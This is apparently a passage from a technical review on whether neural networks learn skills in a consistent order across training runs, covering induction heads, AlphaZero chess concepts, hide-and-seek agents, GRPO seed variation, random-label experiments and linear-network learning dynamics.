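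In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads in this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt it substantially, and the difference grew with model size. But in models with more than 345 million weights, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for the gain from context. So two models can both have induction heads but depend on them to different degrees.

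Induction heads also emerged much earlier in training than function-vector heads. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads and lost that function as the new one developed, but the reverse never happened. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one. In a related case, where transformers had to infer a task from examples, *Beyond Induction Heads* reports several phases of learning, each with its own circuit, instead of the single sudden change seen in simple copying.

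### What determines when the heads form

All the Pythia models train on the same text with the same batch size, so they have all seen the same amount of text at any given step. If their induction heads form at the same step, the shared training recipe could be the reason. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tested this by varying the number of sequences in a batch, *B*, and the number of tokens in each sequence, *C*. They trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million weights on a billion tokens of web text and added six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They defined the onset as the point where the highest prefix-matching score of any head began to rise sharply.

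The table gives approximate averages over three seeds, converted from the published logarithms:

| Sequences per batch | Tokens per sequence | Onset in steps | Onset in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 426 million |

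With larger batches or longer sequences, induction heads formed after fewer steps but more tokens. So which of two runs forms them first can depend on whether researchers count steps or tokens. Seeds made much less difference than batch size and sequence length, which changed the onset in tokens twentyfold. The standard deviation between seeds was about 2% to 16% of the onset. But there were only three seeds, and after the first 100 million tokens, checkpoints were 100 million tokens apart, which makes small differences between the later onsets hard to detect.

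Across all the models, the onset in steps approximately followed

*U* = 574,000 / (*B*^0.37 *C*^0.62).

Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps before onset by about 23% but increases the number of tokens by about 55%. The formula's predicted onsets, measured in tokens, correlated with the observed ones at 0.986. That figure is inflated because both quantities include tokens per step, which varied more than a thousandfold. In models left out of the fit, the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variation in the number of steps.

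Model size had no detectable effect on the onset, which supports the view that the Pythia models form induction heads at about the same time because they share a training recipe. But the 95% confidence interval is wide enough that a model 100 times as large could take between about 0.55 and 1.8 times as many steps to form them. For Pythia's settings, the formula gives an onset of about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. Pythia's nearest checkpoints are at steps 256 and 512, so moderate differences between sizes would be hard to see.

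The comparison across sizes also mixes two training datasets, because Pythia was trained on the Pile and the smaller models on CC100, a collection of web pages. In sequences of 1,024 tokens, a repeated token is followed by the same token as before about 54% of the time in the Pile but only 14% in CC100.

Induction is only useful if text repeats itself reliably. Aoyama and colleagues generated text while controlling how often tokens recurred and how often the same token followed a recurring one. When one token in ten was a repeat, induction heads formed if the next token was the same at least 30% of the time, but not at 10% or 20%. The reliability of repeats mattered more than their frequency. In a separate experiment on natural text, more repetition made the heads stronger but did not significantly change when they formed, although the researchers tested too few settings to rule out a moderate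 effect on timing.

Longer sequences can also delay induction. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a minimal copying task, the time to form an induction head grew with the square of the sequence length, so doubling the length would roughly quadruple the time. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that longer sequences help by providing more tokens per step and, in natural text, more repeats, but hinder because the head has to find the right token among more candidates. In some of their runs with very long sequences, the onset came later again, so the formula may not hold there.

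Simpler prediction methods can also cause delay. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes transformers trained on sequences whose rules changed from one sequence to the next. The models first gave every token equal probability, then used how often each token had appeared in the current sequence, and finally used how often each pair of tokens had appeared. The second method worked well enough to delay learning of the third.

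### The same structure or only the same ability

Liu and colleagues' models learn copying first, but we can't tell why from test scores alone. Inspecting a model's internals can explain the order in which it learns. For induction heads, part of the reason is that the matching head uses the output of the previous-token head. When Olsson and colleagues removed the need for a separate previous-token head, induction came earlier. A dependency like this would produce the same order in any transformer that solves the problem this way, whatever its seed or size.

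Inspecting a network's internals can also reveal changes that don't affect test scores. The gain from context stayed at about 0.4 nats for most of training while the network changed internally, and Pythia's performance on the John and Mary task stayed steady as different heads took over.

Similar behaviour can also come from different structures. In Michaelov and colleagues' study, Mamba and RWKV, which have no attention heads, go through the same phases of word prediction as transformers. Even some of Aoyama and colleagues' transformers, trained on highly repetitive artificial text, learned to complete repeated pairs without high prefix-matching scores, and the researchers don't know how.

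The evidence that models develop structures in the same order is strongest for the induction circuit, which researchers have examined in many model sizes and a few seeds. It is much weaker for later components, such as name-mover heads. Tigges and colleagues studied one training run of each model size, all from the same family, so another seed might develop those components in a different order.

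## Reinforcement learning and self-play

The networks in the previous sections learned from a fixed collection of images or text. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a reward (such as +1 for winning a game), and adjusts its weights to make actions that led to reward more likely. Its behaviour therefore affects the data it learns from next. Two runs that act differently early on will see different data, which can make their behaviour differ even more.

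### How feedback separates runs or brings them back together

A simple model shows both effects. Suppose an agent chooses between openings A and B before each game. It draws a counter at random from a bag that initially holds one A and one B, plays that opening, puts the counter back, and adds another of the same kind if it wins. If the openings are equally good, the share of A counters eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that wins its first few games with A will probably keep playing mostly A. But if A wins even slightly more often than B, A's share approaches 1 in every run, although this may take a very long time.

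We therefore expect runs to agree on whatever the reward clearly favours and to differ where it favours nothing in particular. Supervised networks can also learn different rules depending on the seed, but those rules don't change their training data.

### The order of chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learns chess by playing against itself. Its network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and a predicted result. Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations and usually finds better moves than the network alone. The network then trains to reproduce the search's choices and to predict who won.

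In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for about 200 human chess concepts in the network over a million training steps. For each concept, layer and checkpoint, they trained a linear probe on the network's internal activity. They tested the probes on the same positions from human games at every checkpoint, so any change in accuracy had to come from the network and not from the positions it reached.

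Because probes can pick up information that the network doesn't use, the researchers also predicted the network's own evaluation of a position, *v*, from the values of several concepts *cᵢ*:

*v* ≈ tanh(Σᵢ *wᵢcᵢ* + *b*).

The weight *wᵢ* measures how strongly the evaluation depends on concept *i*, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. Material (the total worth of each side's pieces) came first, at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility (how many squares the pieces attack) began to matter at about 32,000 steps, when many of the probes also started to improve. Control of space came late and had little weight. Standard opening moves spread rapidly between 25,000 and 60,000 steps.

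Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, had reached a similar view from samples of games between checkpoints before he saw these measurements. He thought the network mainly improved at judging material between 16,000 and 32,000 steps, and at judging king safety between 32,000 and 64,000.

Kramnik also suspected that AlphaZero learned tactics before long-term positional play. When the researchers tested this, the checkpoint at 64,000 steps beat the one at 32,000 by 365 Elo points (a measure of playing strength) from tactical openings and 343 from quiet ones. The checkpoint at 128,000 steps beat the one at 64,000 by 152 and 123 points, respectively. The small differences between tactical and quiet openings are weak evidence, partly because quiet openings produce more draws, which can narrow the measured gap regardless of what the players have learned. McGrath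 and colleagues call the evidence circumstantial.

The order is also only approximate. According to the paper, most of the learning about material happens between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, and mobility enters the evaluation gradually over the same period. The timing also depends on the training settings. A newer copy of the network took over the self-play games every 1,000 steps, and the researchers expect that a faster or slower schedule would change when openings appear.

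McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second training run and reported that the concepts developed with remarkable consistency. Two runs could have revealed a large disagreement, but they are too few to establish that the order is consistent or to estimate how often large disagreements occur.

### Where separately trained chess players differ

For openings, the researchers compared more runs. In the Ruy Lopez, White's third move is to bring a bishop to b5, and Black's two main replies are the Berlin defence (knight to f6) and the older pawn move to a6. After a million steps, four runs gave these replies the following probabilities:

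| Run | Knight to f6 | Pawn to a6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Two runs strongly preferred one reply, and two strongly preferred the other. According to the paper, there is no major theoretical difference between the replies, so the reward hardly favours either. We would expect this split from the counter model, although the researchers didn't test whether early luck caused it.

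All the runs learned to avoid poor first moves. At the start, the network gave White's 20 possible first moves roughly equal probabilities, with an entropy of 4.32 bits. By the end, the entropy had fallen to 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits in three runs, about the same as for seven or eight equally likely moves.

AlphaZero starts by trying everything and then narrows its choices, whereas human players started from a convention and gradually found alternatives. Nearly all recorded games from before 1800 begin by moving the king's pawn two squares, and the entropy of their first moves is only 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, the entropy of top players' first moves had risen to 1.87 bits. The rules of chess therefore don't fix the order in which a learner discovers openings.

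### Concepts in play and inside the network

The chess probes tested the network without its search. Testing the network separately from the complete agent matters because the agent may use a concept before its network represents it. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studied an AlphaZero agent for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The paper tested nine concepts, such as the bridge, a pair of pieces that the opponent can't separate because there are two ways to join them.

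For each concept, they trained probes on 2,500 boards with and without the pattern. They measured how much more accurate these probes were than probes trained on consistently scrambled boards, which contain the same information but no meaningful patterns. They also built 100 boards on which the agent would lose unless it used the concept correctly.

For most concepts, the agent began to improve in play before the probes did. This seems to be because the search can find a winning reply by trying out moves. The network trains to imitate the search, so it learns the pattern later. The comparison is somewhat rough because Lovering and colleagues dated the start of learning to the first 5% improvement over the baseline, and 5% may not mean the same thing on two such different tests.

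The Hex agent didn't learn the concepts in any obvious order. It learned simple and complex concepts in parallel, and even learned which cells are neighbours at about the same time as the rest. It never fully learned to avoid dead cells, where a move can't affect the result, and still played in them in about a quarter of the tests at the end of training. Its reward depended only on winning, so a wasted move in a won position carried no penalty.

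Lovering and colleagues drew their main results from a single trained agent. They also examined three agents of other sizes, but only one run of each, so the study can't show whether an agent trained from another seed would learn the concepts in the same way. The study also doesn't contradict the chess results, since the games, networks and measures all differ.

### Six stages of hide-and-seek

When agents compete, each side's progress changes the problem the other has to solve. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Hiders received +1 at each moment when all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and seekers received the opposite. Neither team was rewarded for using objects. Before each chase, the hiders had time to prepare while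 the seekers couldn't move.

| Strategy | Appears after about |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | start of training |
| Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them in place | 25 million games |
| Seekers climb into the forts using ramps | 100 million |
| Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them | 110 million |
| Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the fort | 380 million |
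| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | later |

The researchers ran three seeds and describe one sequence of stages for all three, but much of this order was bound to be shared, because each strategy is mostly useful only after the one before it has appeared. Hiders gain nothing by locking up the ramps until seekers use them, and seekers don't need ramps until there are forts to climb into.

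How far the agents get depends partly on the training setup. Halving the batch size, the amount of play behind each update, from 64,000 to 32,000 made little difference to the number of games needed to reach the fourth stage. With 16,000 or 8,000, the runs never converged. In another test, the network that estimates future reward during training received only the agents' own observations instead of the whole scene. With the same amount of compute, those agents never got beyond using ramps.

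The stages agents reached also depended on the environment. In a world without walls, they reached only four. With one agent per team and no walls, they reached two, and in some versions the hiders carried boxes as moving shields instead of building forts. The sequence did hold under some changes. In a simpler world with a single room, where agents couldn't lock ramps, hiders still learned to defend against ramp use by pulling the ramp into the room before blocking the doors.

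Other rules led the hiders to different solutions. In one game, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. They learned to push the immobile seekers into a corner and wall them in, rather than build a large fort around the food as Baker and colleagues had expected. In another, hiders earned extra reward for eating food that reappeared in random places. They built a fort around the whole food area when it was small and central, but when it was larger, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. These differences come from the rules, so they can't be used to estimate how often seeds diverge within one game.

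The agents also lost abilities as they progressed. To test for object permanence, the researchers had agents watch boxes disappear behind walls, then trained a small classifier on the agents' memory to count how many boxes had gone each way. Agents from the first stage did much better than those from any later stage.

### Why starting success should matter for language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. In a common method, GRPO, the model writes several answers to a problem and each one receives a reward, say 1 if correct and 0 if not. The training signal for answer *i* is

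*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

where both statistics cover the group of answers to that problem. If the answers are all right or all wrong, there is nothing to learn from. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p*, a group of *k* answers contains both kinds with probability

1 − *p*ᵏ − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With 16 answers, this is nearly 1 when *p* is 50%, but only 15% when *p* is 1%.

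A simplified calculation suggests how this could produce a shared order. Suppose groups are large and training on one problem doesn't affect any other. The success rate then grows at a speed proportional to [*p*(1 − *p*)]^(3/2), and the time it takes to rise from *p*₀ to 50% is proportional to

2(1 − 2*p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)).

A problem that starts at 1% takes about 3.7 times as long as one that starts at 10%. Every run from the same starting model would therefore solve the initially easier problems first, apart from chance variation.

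Developers often remove the easiest and hardest problems. For a set of science and mathematics questions with images, *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes sampling 16 answers per question from the starting model and discarding questions with no correct answers or more than 75% correct. This concentrates training on problems that provide a useful signal, but it also removes many of the problems that would best show whether models learn problems in order of their initial success rate.

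A reinforcement learning run can stall if the model rarely succeeds at first. *WinDOM* (2026) trained models to locate items on a screen. Reinforcement learning failed when it started directly from a base model with 2 billion weights. Badly formatted answers dominated the early rewards, and accuracy never exceeded 30%. A model that had already had too much supervised training also didn't improve, however long reinforcement learning continued.

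Yet a problem's initial success rate can't be the whole explanation, because training on some problems helps with others. *AuXSpec* (2026) tested a model that writes formal descriptions of what programs should do, before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 256 attempts at each of 300 test problems. Both versions solved 256 of the problems, the later version alone solved another 33, and the earlier version alone solved 1. A problem with a 1% success rate would be solved at least once in 256 attempts about 92% of the time, so most of the 33 probably started at around 1% or less. Because the model was tested only before and after training, the results don't show when it learned each problem.

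### How much seeds differ

The seed affects less in these experiments than in ordinary training because the runs start from the same trained model. In *WinDOM*, three runs with different seeds began with identical weights. The seed determined which 8,000 problems the model trained on, their order, and the random choices in its answers. Such runs may agree simply because they started from the same model.

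Runs with different seeds usually reach similar average accuracy. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged 48.4% on six mathematics benchmarks with a 1.5-billion-weight model and 58.9% with a 7-billion-weight one, with standard deviations below half a percentage point. In *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), accuracy at each difficulty level of Sudoku was also similar across seeds, with standard deviations below 4 points. But that method adjusts the difficulty of the training puzzles, so it's a poor test of whether models would progress from easy to hard on their own.

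Runs with different seeds don't always agree, though. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) trained language agents with three seeds and found standard deviations of 5, 6 and 12 points on three kinds of task. Similar averages can also hide differences on individual benchmarks. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026), which used a modified form of GRPO, the overall scores of three runs were within 0.06 points of each other, but the standard deviation on one of the eight benchmarks was 1.2 points.

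Runs with different seeds can differ more in the length of their answers than in their accuracy. *QLPO* (2026) reports that three GRPO runs of a 7-billion-weight model had an average accuracy of 68.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, while the length of their answers varied by about 12% around its average. As with the two replies to the Ruy Lopez, the runs may differ more in length because the reward for correctness doesn't directly favour long or short answers.

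The range of problems a model can solve may vary too. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared three GRPO runs on problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition:

| Seed | Success on one attempt | Problems solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4% | 43.3% |
| 42 | 7.6% | 47.8% |
| 123 | 8.7% | 44.4% |

The seed that did worst on single attempts solved the most problems when given 256 attempts at each. The percentages are consistent with a test of 90 problems, in which case the largest gap would be only four problems, and chance could easily produce it.

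These scores measure final ability, so they cannot show whether every run solves the easy problems first. A direct test would record each problem's success rate throughout several runs, rank the problems in each run by when they were learned, and compare those rankings with each other and with the starting success rates.

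## Experiments in which the shared order breaks down

Different training runs of AlphaZero came to prefer different replies to the Ruy Lopez, where two replies are about equally good. If networks share a learning order because some things in their training data are more common or simpler than others, they should learn in different orders when those differences are small. Researchers have built datasets with no obviously easy examples, scrambled the labels of real images, and trained networks on data that fits two different rules.

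### Artificial data that networks learn in no common order

Hacohen and colleagues made two artificial datasets to test whether gradient descent always produces a shared order. The first consists of Gabor patches, which are small blurred stripes. It has 12 categories of 100 images, and each category combines one of three colours with one of four orientations, 45 degrees apart. Within a category, the orientation varies by up to 30 degrees either way, so neighbouring categories overlap.

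The researchers trained 100 copies of a small convolutional network on these Gabor patches. For most real photographs, nearly all the networks had been right or nearly all had been wrong, so the distribution across images of the share of networks that were right had two peaks, near 0 and 1. With Gabor patches, the distribution had a single peak, which moved slowly towards 1 and grew wider. Two peaks partly reappeared on the test images, but only at the end of training.

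In the second dataset, each "image" is a list of 3,072 random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. The numbers average 0 in one category and 0.1 in the other, so the categories overlap. The researchers trained 100 fully connected networks on this dataset. Throughout training, the results looked like those of classifiers that get images right independently of one another.

Each number alone barely helps to tell the categories apart, but the best possible classifier using all of them would be right about 99.7% of the time, because the centres of the clouds are 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, standard deviations apart. Since every number provides the same small amount of evidence, a network could equally well start with any of them. If one network relied on 100 of the numbers and another on a different 100, both would be about 69% accurate, but they would be right about unrelated sets of images.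 Real networks don't divide the numbers so neatly, but random starting weights could have a similar effect.

These experiments show that gradient descent does not impose a common learning order on every dataset. The artificial datasets differ from photographs in many ways at once, so the experiments don't identify which differences are responsible.

### Real images with random labels

Hacohen and colleagues randomly assigned one of the five labels to each photograph in their small-mammal dataset, leaving the rest of the dataset unchanged. The networks memorised all the training images but did no better than chance on the test images. The two-peak score, which is 0 for two perfect peaks and 2 for a bell curve, was at least 1.07 on the training images and 1.35 on the test images, compared with at most 0.22 with the true labels.

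The researchers also had to turn off dropout, which randomly disables units during training, so that the networks could fit the random labels. This probably doesn't explain the difference, because networks trained on the true labels shared an order with or without dropout.

The appearance of the images alone is therefore not enough to produce the strong agreement seen with true labels. One likely reason is that true labels let a network learn many images at once. A feature that most hamsters share helps the network classify most hamster images, whereas random labels have to be memorised more or less one by one.

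Pliushch and colleagues explicitly disagree with Hacohen and colleagues. They trained five DenseNets on CIFAR-10 with random labels and found that the networks still agreed, although accuracy and agreement both rose more slowly than with true labels. They attribute the agreement to the structure of the images themselves.

The two findings may be compatible, because the studies measured agreement differently. Pliushch and colleagues' stricter measure, which depends on how many images all five networks got right, can be well above chance even when there is no sign of two peaks. For example, suppose networks with 50% accuracy have a different chance of success on each image, and these chances form a single hump around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The two-peak score would be about 1.3, similar to the values for shuffled labels, but all five networks would be correct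 on about 9% of the images, three times as many as if every image were equally hard.

Random labels probably weaken the shared order a great deal without removing it, perhaps because some images are easier to memorise than others. The studies used different images and networks, which could explain some of the disagreement.

### A learner that isn't a neural network

Using AdaBoost instead of a neural network changes the learner but keeps the images and true labels. AdaBoost trains a series of simple classifiers, giving more weight each time to the images that the previous classifier got wrong, and combines their votes. Accuracy rises as classifiers are added, so the images can be ordered by when AdaBoost learns to classify them.

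Hacohen and colleagues used AdaBoost to combine up to 100 linear classifiers on CIFAR-10, and compared the order in which it learned the images with the order in which 100 convolutional networks learned them. The correlation was 0.35, so one order accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. The networks learned most of the images that AdaBoost learned, so the two differed mainly in when they learned these images. The researchers then gave AdaBoost the internal features of Inception-V3, a network already trained on ImageNet, instead of pixels. AdaBoost became much more accurate, but the correlation fell to 0.05.

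This is good evidence against the view that typical images come first for any learner. But AdaBoost is an unusual comparison, because it puts more and more weight on the images it gets wrong. Other simple methods may be closer to networks. Pliushch and colleagues cite work by Mangalam and Prabhu, who found that networks first learn the examples that shallow methods such as random forests classify correctly. The Inception-V3 test also changed both the learner and the input, so networks trained on those same features might have learned the images in a different order too.

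### Seeds that lead to different rules

Agreement between networks can break down more completely when two rules give the same answers on all the training data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of brackets as valid or invalid. The valid training sequences were properly nested, like "(())()", and the invalid ones had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore classify all of them correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting each type of bracket.

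Li and colleagues distinguished the two rules with sequences like "())(", which have equal numbers of each bracket but are not properly nested. A network that only counts brackets would score 0% on these, and one that checks the nesting would score 100%. All 270 networks were at least 99% accurate on ordinary sequences. On the improperly nested ones, 66 networks scored exactly 0% and 28 scored at least 90%. Nearly two-thirds scored somewhere in between, some of them close to 0%, although the researchers describe rule-following as all-or-nothing.

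Some of this variation came from the networks' design. Networks with one layer never learned to check nesting, those with two layers tended to learn it, and those with three varied widely. The seed could matter just as much. In otherwise identical networks, changing only the starting weights or only the data order sometimes changed the score by more than 90 percentage points.

Even so, the networks had some stages in common. Those that adopted counting often did so at about the time they mastered the ordinary sequences, while those that adopted nesting often did so much later. Many one-layer networks also seemed to judge unfamiliar sequences by their first bracket for a time. Most then switched to counting, but 18 of the 30 trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, still used the first bracket at the end of training.

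Seeds can also matter when runs start from the same trained network. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained image models to judge whether two objects in a picture were the same, then tested them on kinds of object not used in that training. A vision transformer trained on squiggles was nearly perfect with most seeds but much worse with one of the five. A ResNet-50 trained on handwritten characters was more than 80% accurate with three seeds and much worse with the other two.

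No other combination of model and training images had such a split. But with only five seeds, the researchers had about a one-in-three chance of missing a failure that affects one run in five, so splits may be more common than they appear.

Both studies mainly compare what networks do at the end of training, but their results still imply a limit on how far networks can share a learning order. A network that settles on counting never learns to check nesting, so that skill has no place in the order for that run.

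### Emergent abilities that only some runs acquire

If only some seeds learn a skill, comparing one model of each size can be misleading. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't.

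Networks with one layer always failed on the longer sums, however wide they were. A cluster of successful runs (those above 20% accuracy) appeared abruptly once networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. As networks grew further, the share of successful runs and their average accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a larger size.

Suppose, for example, that the chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single jump from failure to success, which could come between any two neighbouring sizes. Most of the rest of the time, a larger model would fail where a smaller one had succeeded. In neither case would the researcher see that the chance of learning the skill rises steadily with size.

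The runs still clustered when Zhao and colleagues scored each sum by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a measure without a sharp cutoff, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the clusters.

To test larger models, they replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of a trained Qwen2.5 model with random weights, and then continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. For the model with 0.5 billion weights, the share of MMLU questions made a large difference:

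| Share of MMLU in the training data | Accuracy on MMLU across 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | near 0% in most runs |
| 10% | near 0% in some runs, 25% or more in others |
| Over 20% | around 25% or more in every run |

Guessing gives 25%, so a score near 0% means the model didn't answer in the required format. The split therefore mainly reflects whether the model learned the format, rather than differences in knowledge. The model with 1.5 billion weights reliably learned the format when only 10% of the data came from MMLU.

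The general training loss of the 80 runs had a smooth distribution with a single peak, without the clusters seen on MMLU. Comparisons that match models by loss, such as those between different sizes, could therefore miss this kind of difference. For example, Du and colleagues' three large runs can't show whether other seeds would learn to answer exam questions at the same loss.

### Changing the training data

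The MMLU experiment suggests that the training mixture can determine whether seeds agree. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found the same with a rule of grammar in *Sometimes I am a Tree*. Their transformers learned to turn statements into questions. The correct question for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", which moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. A model that moves the first auxiliary verb instead produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The questions in the training data were compatible with both rules.

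The researchers also trained most of the models to copy statements, and varied how many of these had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing". They trained 50 models on each mixture, each with a different seed. Without any statements of this kind, none of the models learned the correct rule. When all the copied statements had such a clause, the models strongly favoured the correct rule. With some mixtures, some of the stable runs scored 0% on unambiguous questions and the others scored 100%.

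In other runs, accuracy never settled. Qin and colleagues measured this instability as the average change in accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. In the least stable runs, accuracy swung widely throughout training, so a learning time would depend heavily on which checkpoint happened to pass the threshold.

These interventions changed which rule a model learned, but changing the data can also affect when it learns several skills. Cheng and colleagues trained models to predict the next step of formal logic proofs built from 247 rules, then trained them on web text. The training on logic helped the models learn many simple tasks sooner. Between the two stages, the researchers discarded the parts of the model that read and produce symbols and kept only the layers between them, so the benefit can't have come from vocabulary.

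Their results give clearer evidence about pace than about order. With or without preparation, the models reached about 80% on the BLiMP grammar tests within 10 to 25 billion tokens and then hardly improved, while their average score on the other tasks kept rising until the end of training. So the broad sequence stayed the same, with most grammar learned early.

The logic model finished 5.5 to 6.7 percentage points ahead of the best alternative on the kinds of task where its advantage was clearest. Individual tasks could have changed position in the order, but category averages can't show whether they did. Renduchintala and Bhatia compared only final scores in their experiment with added grammar examples, so that experiment can't show whether the order changed either.

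Another approach is to use a curriculum, which controls when a network sees each example. Hacohen and colleagues used the networks' own learning order as a curriculum, and it didn't seem to improve learning. This result doesn't show whether a different curriculum would change the order.

### How large the differences need to be

The experiments suggest that networks agree when differences in frequency or simplicity are large enough to outweigh chance. The best support comes from the studies that varied the training mixture. Nearly all the Qwen runs failed to learn the format when there were few exam questions, all of them learned it when there were many, and the runs split only at intermediate numbers. The grammar models also agreed much more when the copied statements were all of one kind than with some of the mixtures.

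Results on the Gabor dataset fit a shared learning order less well. If its orientations are evenly spread, half the patches could belong to a neighbouring category and the other half are unambiguous. For most of training there was only one peak, whereas we might expect two, with every network learning the unambiguous half first. This may be because the categories are nearly interchangeable, so each network can start with different colours and orientations.

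Runs can disagree even when the training data strongly favours one rule. Zhao and colleagues repeated the question-forming experiment with 80 seeds, and some runs learned the wrong rule even when every copied statement favoured the correct one. They suggest that the sentences weren't varied enough. Larger models also agreed less in this experiment. When 90% of the copied statements favoured the correct rule, most three-layer models were about 70% accurate, whereas some six-layer models scored 100% and others 0%.

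Simplicity is also hard to measure in advance. In the bracket experiment, weight decay made counting more likely in networks with one or three layers, but nesting more likely in networks with two. So which rule is simpler seems to depend on the network as well as the data. If we call a difference in simplicity large only because networks agreed, no result could contradict the explanation. Frequency is a better test because researchers can set it before training.

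## Mathematical explanations of a shared order

For a sufficiently simple network, we can calculate how large a difference in the data has to be to outweigh chance.

### A network with an exact solution

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) analyses a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear operations. Its output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*, where *x* is the input and *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the weights of its two layers. Because these weights are multiplied together, the network learns in bursts separated by plateaus, as larger networks often do.

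The training data for such a network breaks down into patterns, each linking a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs. In data about living things, one pattern might link being an animal to moving and having eyes, while a weaker one links being a bird to having feathers. A pattern's strength, *s*, is a singular value of the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. It is larger if the pattern covers more examples or more outputs.

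Let *u* be the size of the pattern in the network so far, which is the product of its weights in the two layers. If the learning rate is small, *u* follows

τ d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*),

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. At first *u* grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to *s*, and then it levels off at *s*. If it starts at *u*₀, the network has learned half the pattern at time

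*t* = (1/2*s*) ln((*s* − *u*₀)/*u*₀),

in units of τ. Some values are:

| Strength | Starting size | Half learned at |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 3.45 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 1.73 |

Making both starting sizes ten times larger speeds up the learning of the strong and the weak pattern but doesn't change their order. The pattern of strength 1 would have to start at about 0.11 to be learned as early as a pattern of strength 4 that starts at 0.001, which is more than a hundred times smaller. If both patterns have strength 2, the one that starts larger is learned first. The starting sizes come from the random initial weights, so the order then depends on the seed. The seed can even reverse the order when the strengths differ slightly. A pattern of strength 2.2 that starts at 0.001 takes 1.75 units of time, slightly longer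 than a pattern of strength 2 that starts at 0.002.

The model also suggests why small networks might learn in the same order as large ones. A network with fewer hidden units than there are patterns learns only the strongest patterns, one for each unit. A narrow network would therefore learn the first part of a wide network's sequence and stop.

The seed matters more in deeper networks. With very many layers, the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/(*su*₀), so doubling the starting size *u*₀ speeds up learning as much as doubling the strength *s*. The network could then learn the pattern of strength 1 before the pattern of strength 4 if the weaker pattern started just over four times larger.

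The formula assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated, that the patterns don't interfere with one another, and that the two layers start with equal weights for each pattern. When Saxe and colleagues simulated networks that started from small random weights instead, the learning curves were close to the formula's. A network with a nonlinear operation behaved similarly, but they warn that this probably depends on the task.

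### How often two skills swap places

We can apply the same reasoning to any two skills, whatever determines their typical learning times. Suppose the typical times differ by *d*, and each skill's time varies independently between seeds, following a normal distribution with standard deviation *v*. The difference between the two times then has a standard deviation of *v*√2, so the chance that the skills swap places is

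*P* = Φ(−*d*/(*v*√2)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. The chance is about 24% if *d* equals *v*, 8% if *d* is 2*v*, and 1.7% if *d* is 3*v*. Only independent variation matters here, since a seed that delays both skills equally doesn't make them swap.

Two runs can disagree about the order of many neighbouring skills even when their learning times are highly correlated. If ten skills were spaced *v* apart, each pair of neighbours would swap in about one run in four, yet the learning times in two runs would have a correlation of about 0.89. The 48 small GPT-2s that Evanson and colleagues tested on grammar had an average rank correlation of 0.743. If learning times are normally distributed, this implies that two runs disagree about the order of roughly 23% of pairs of tests.

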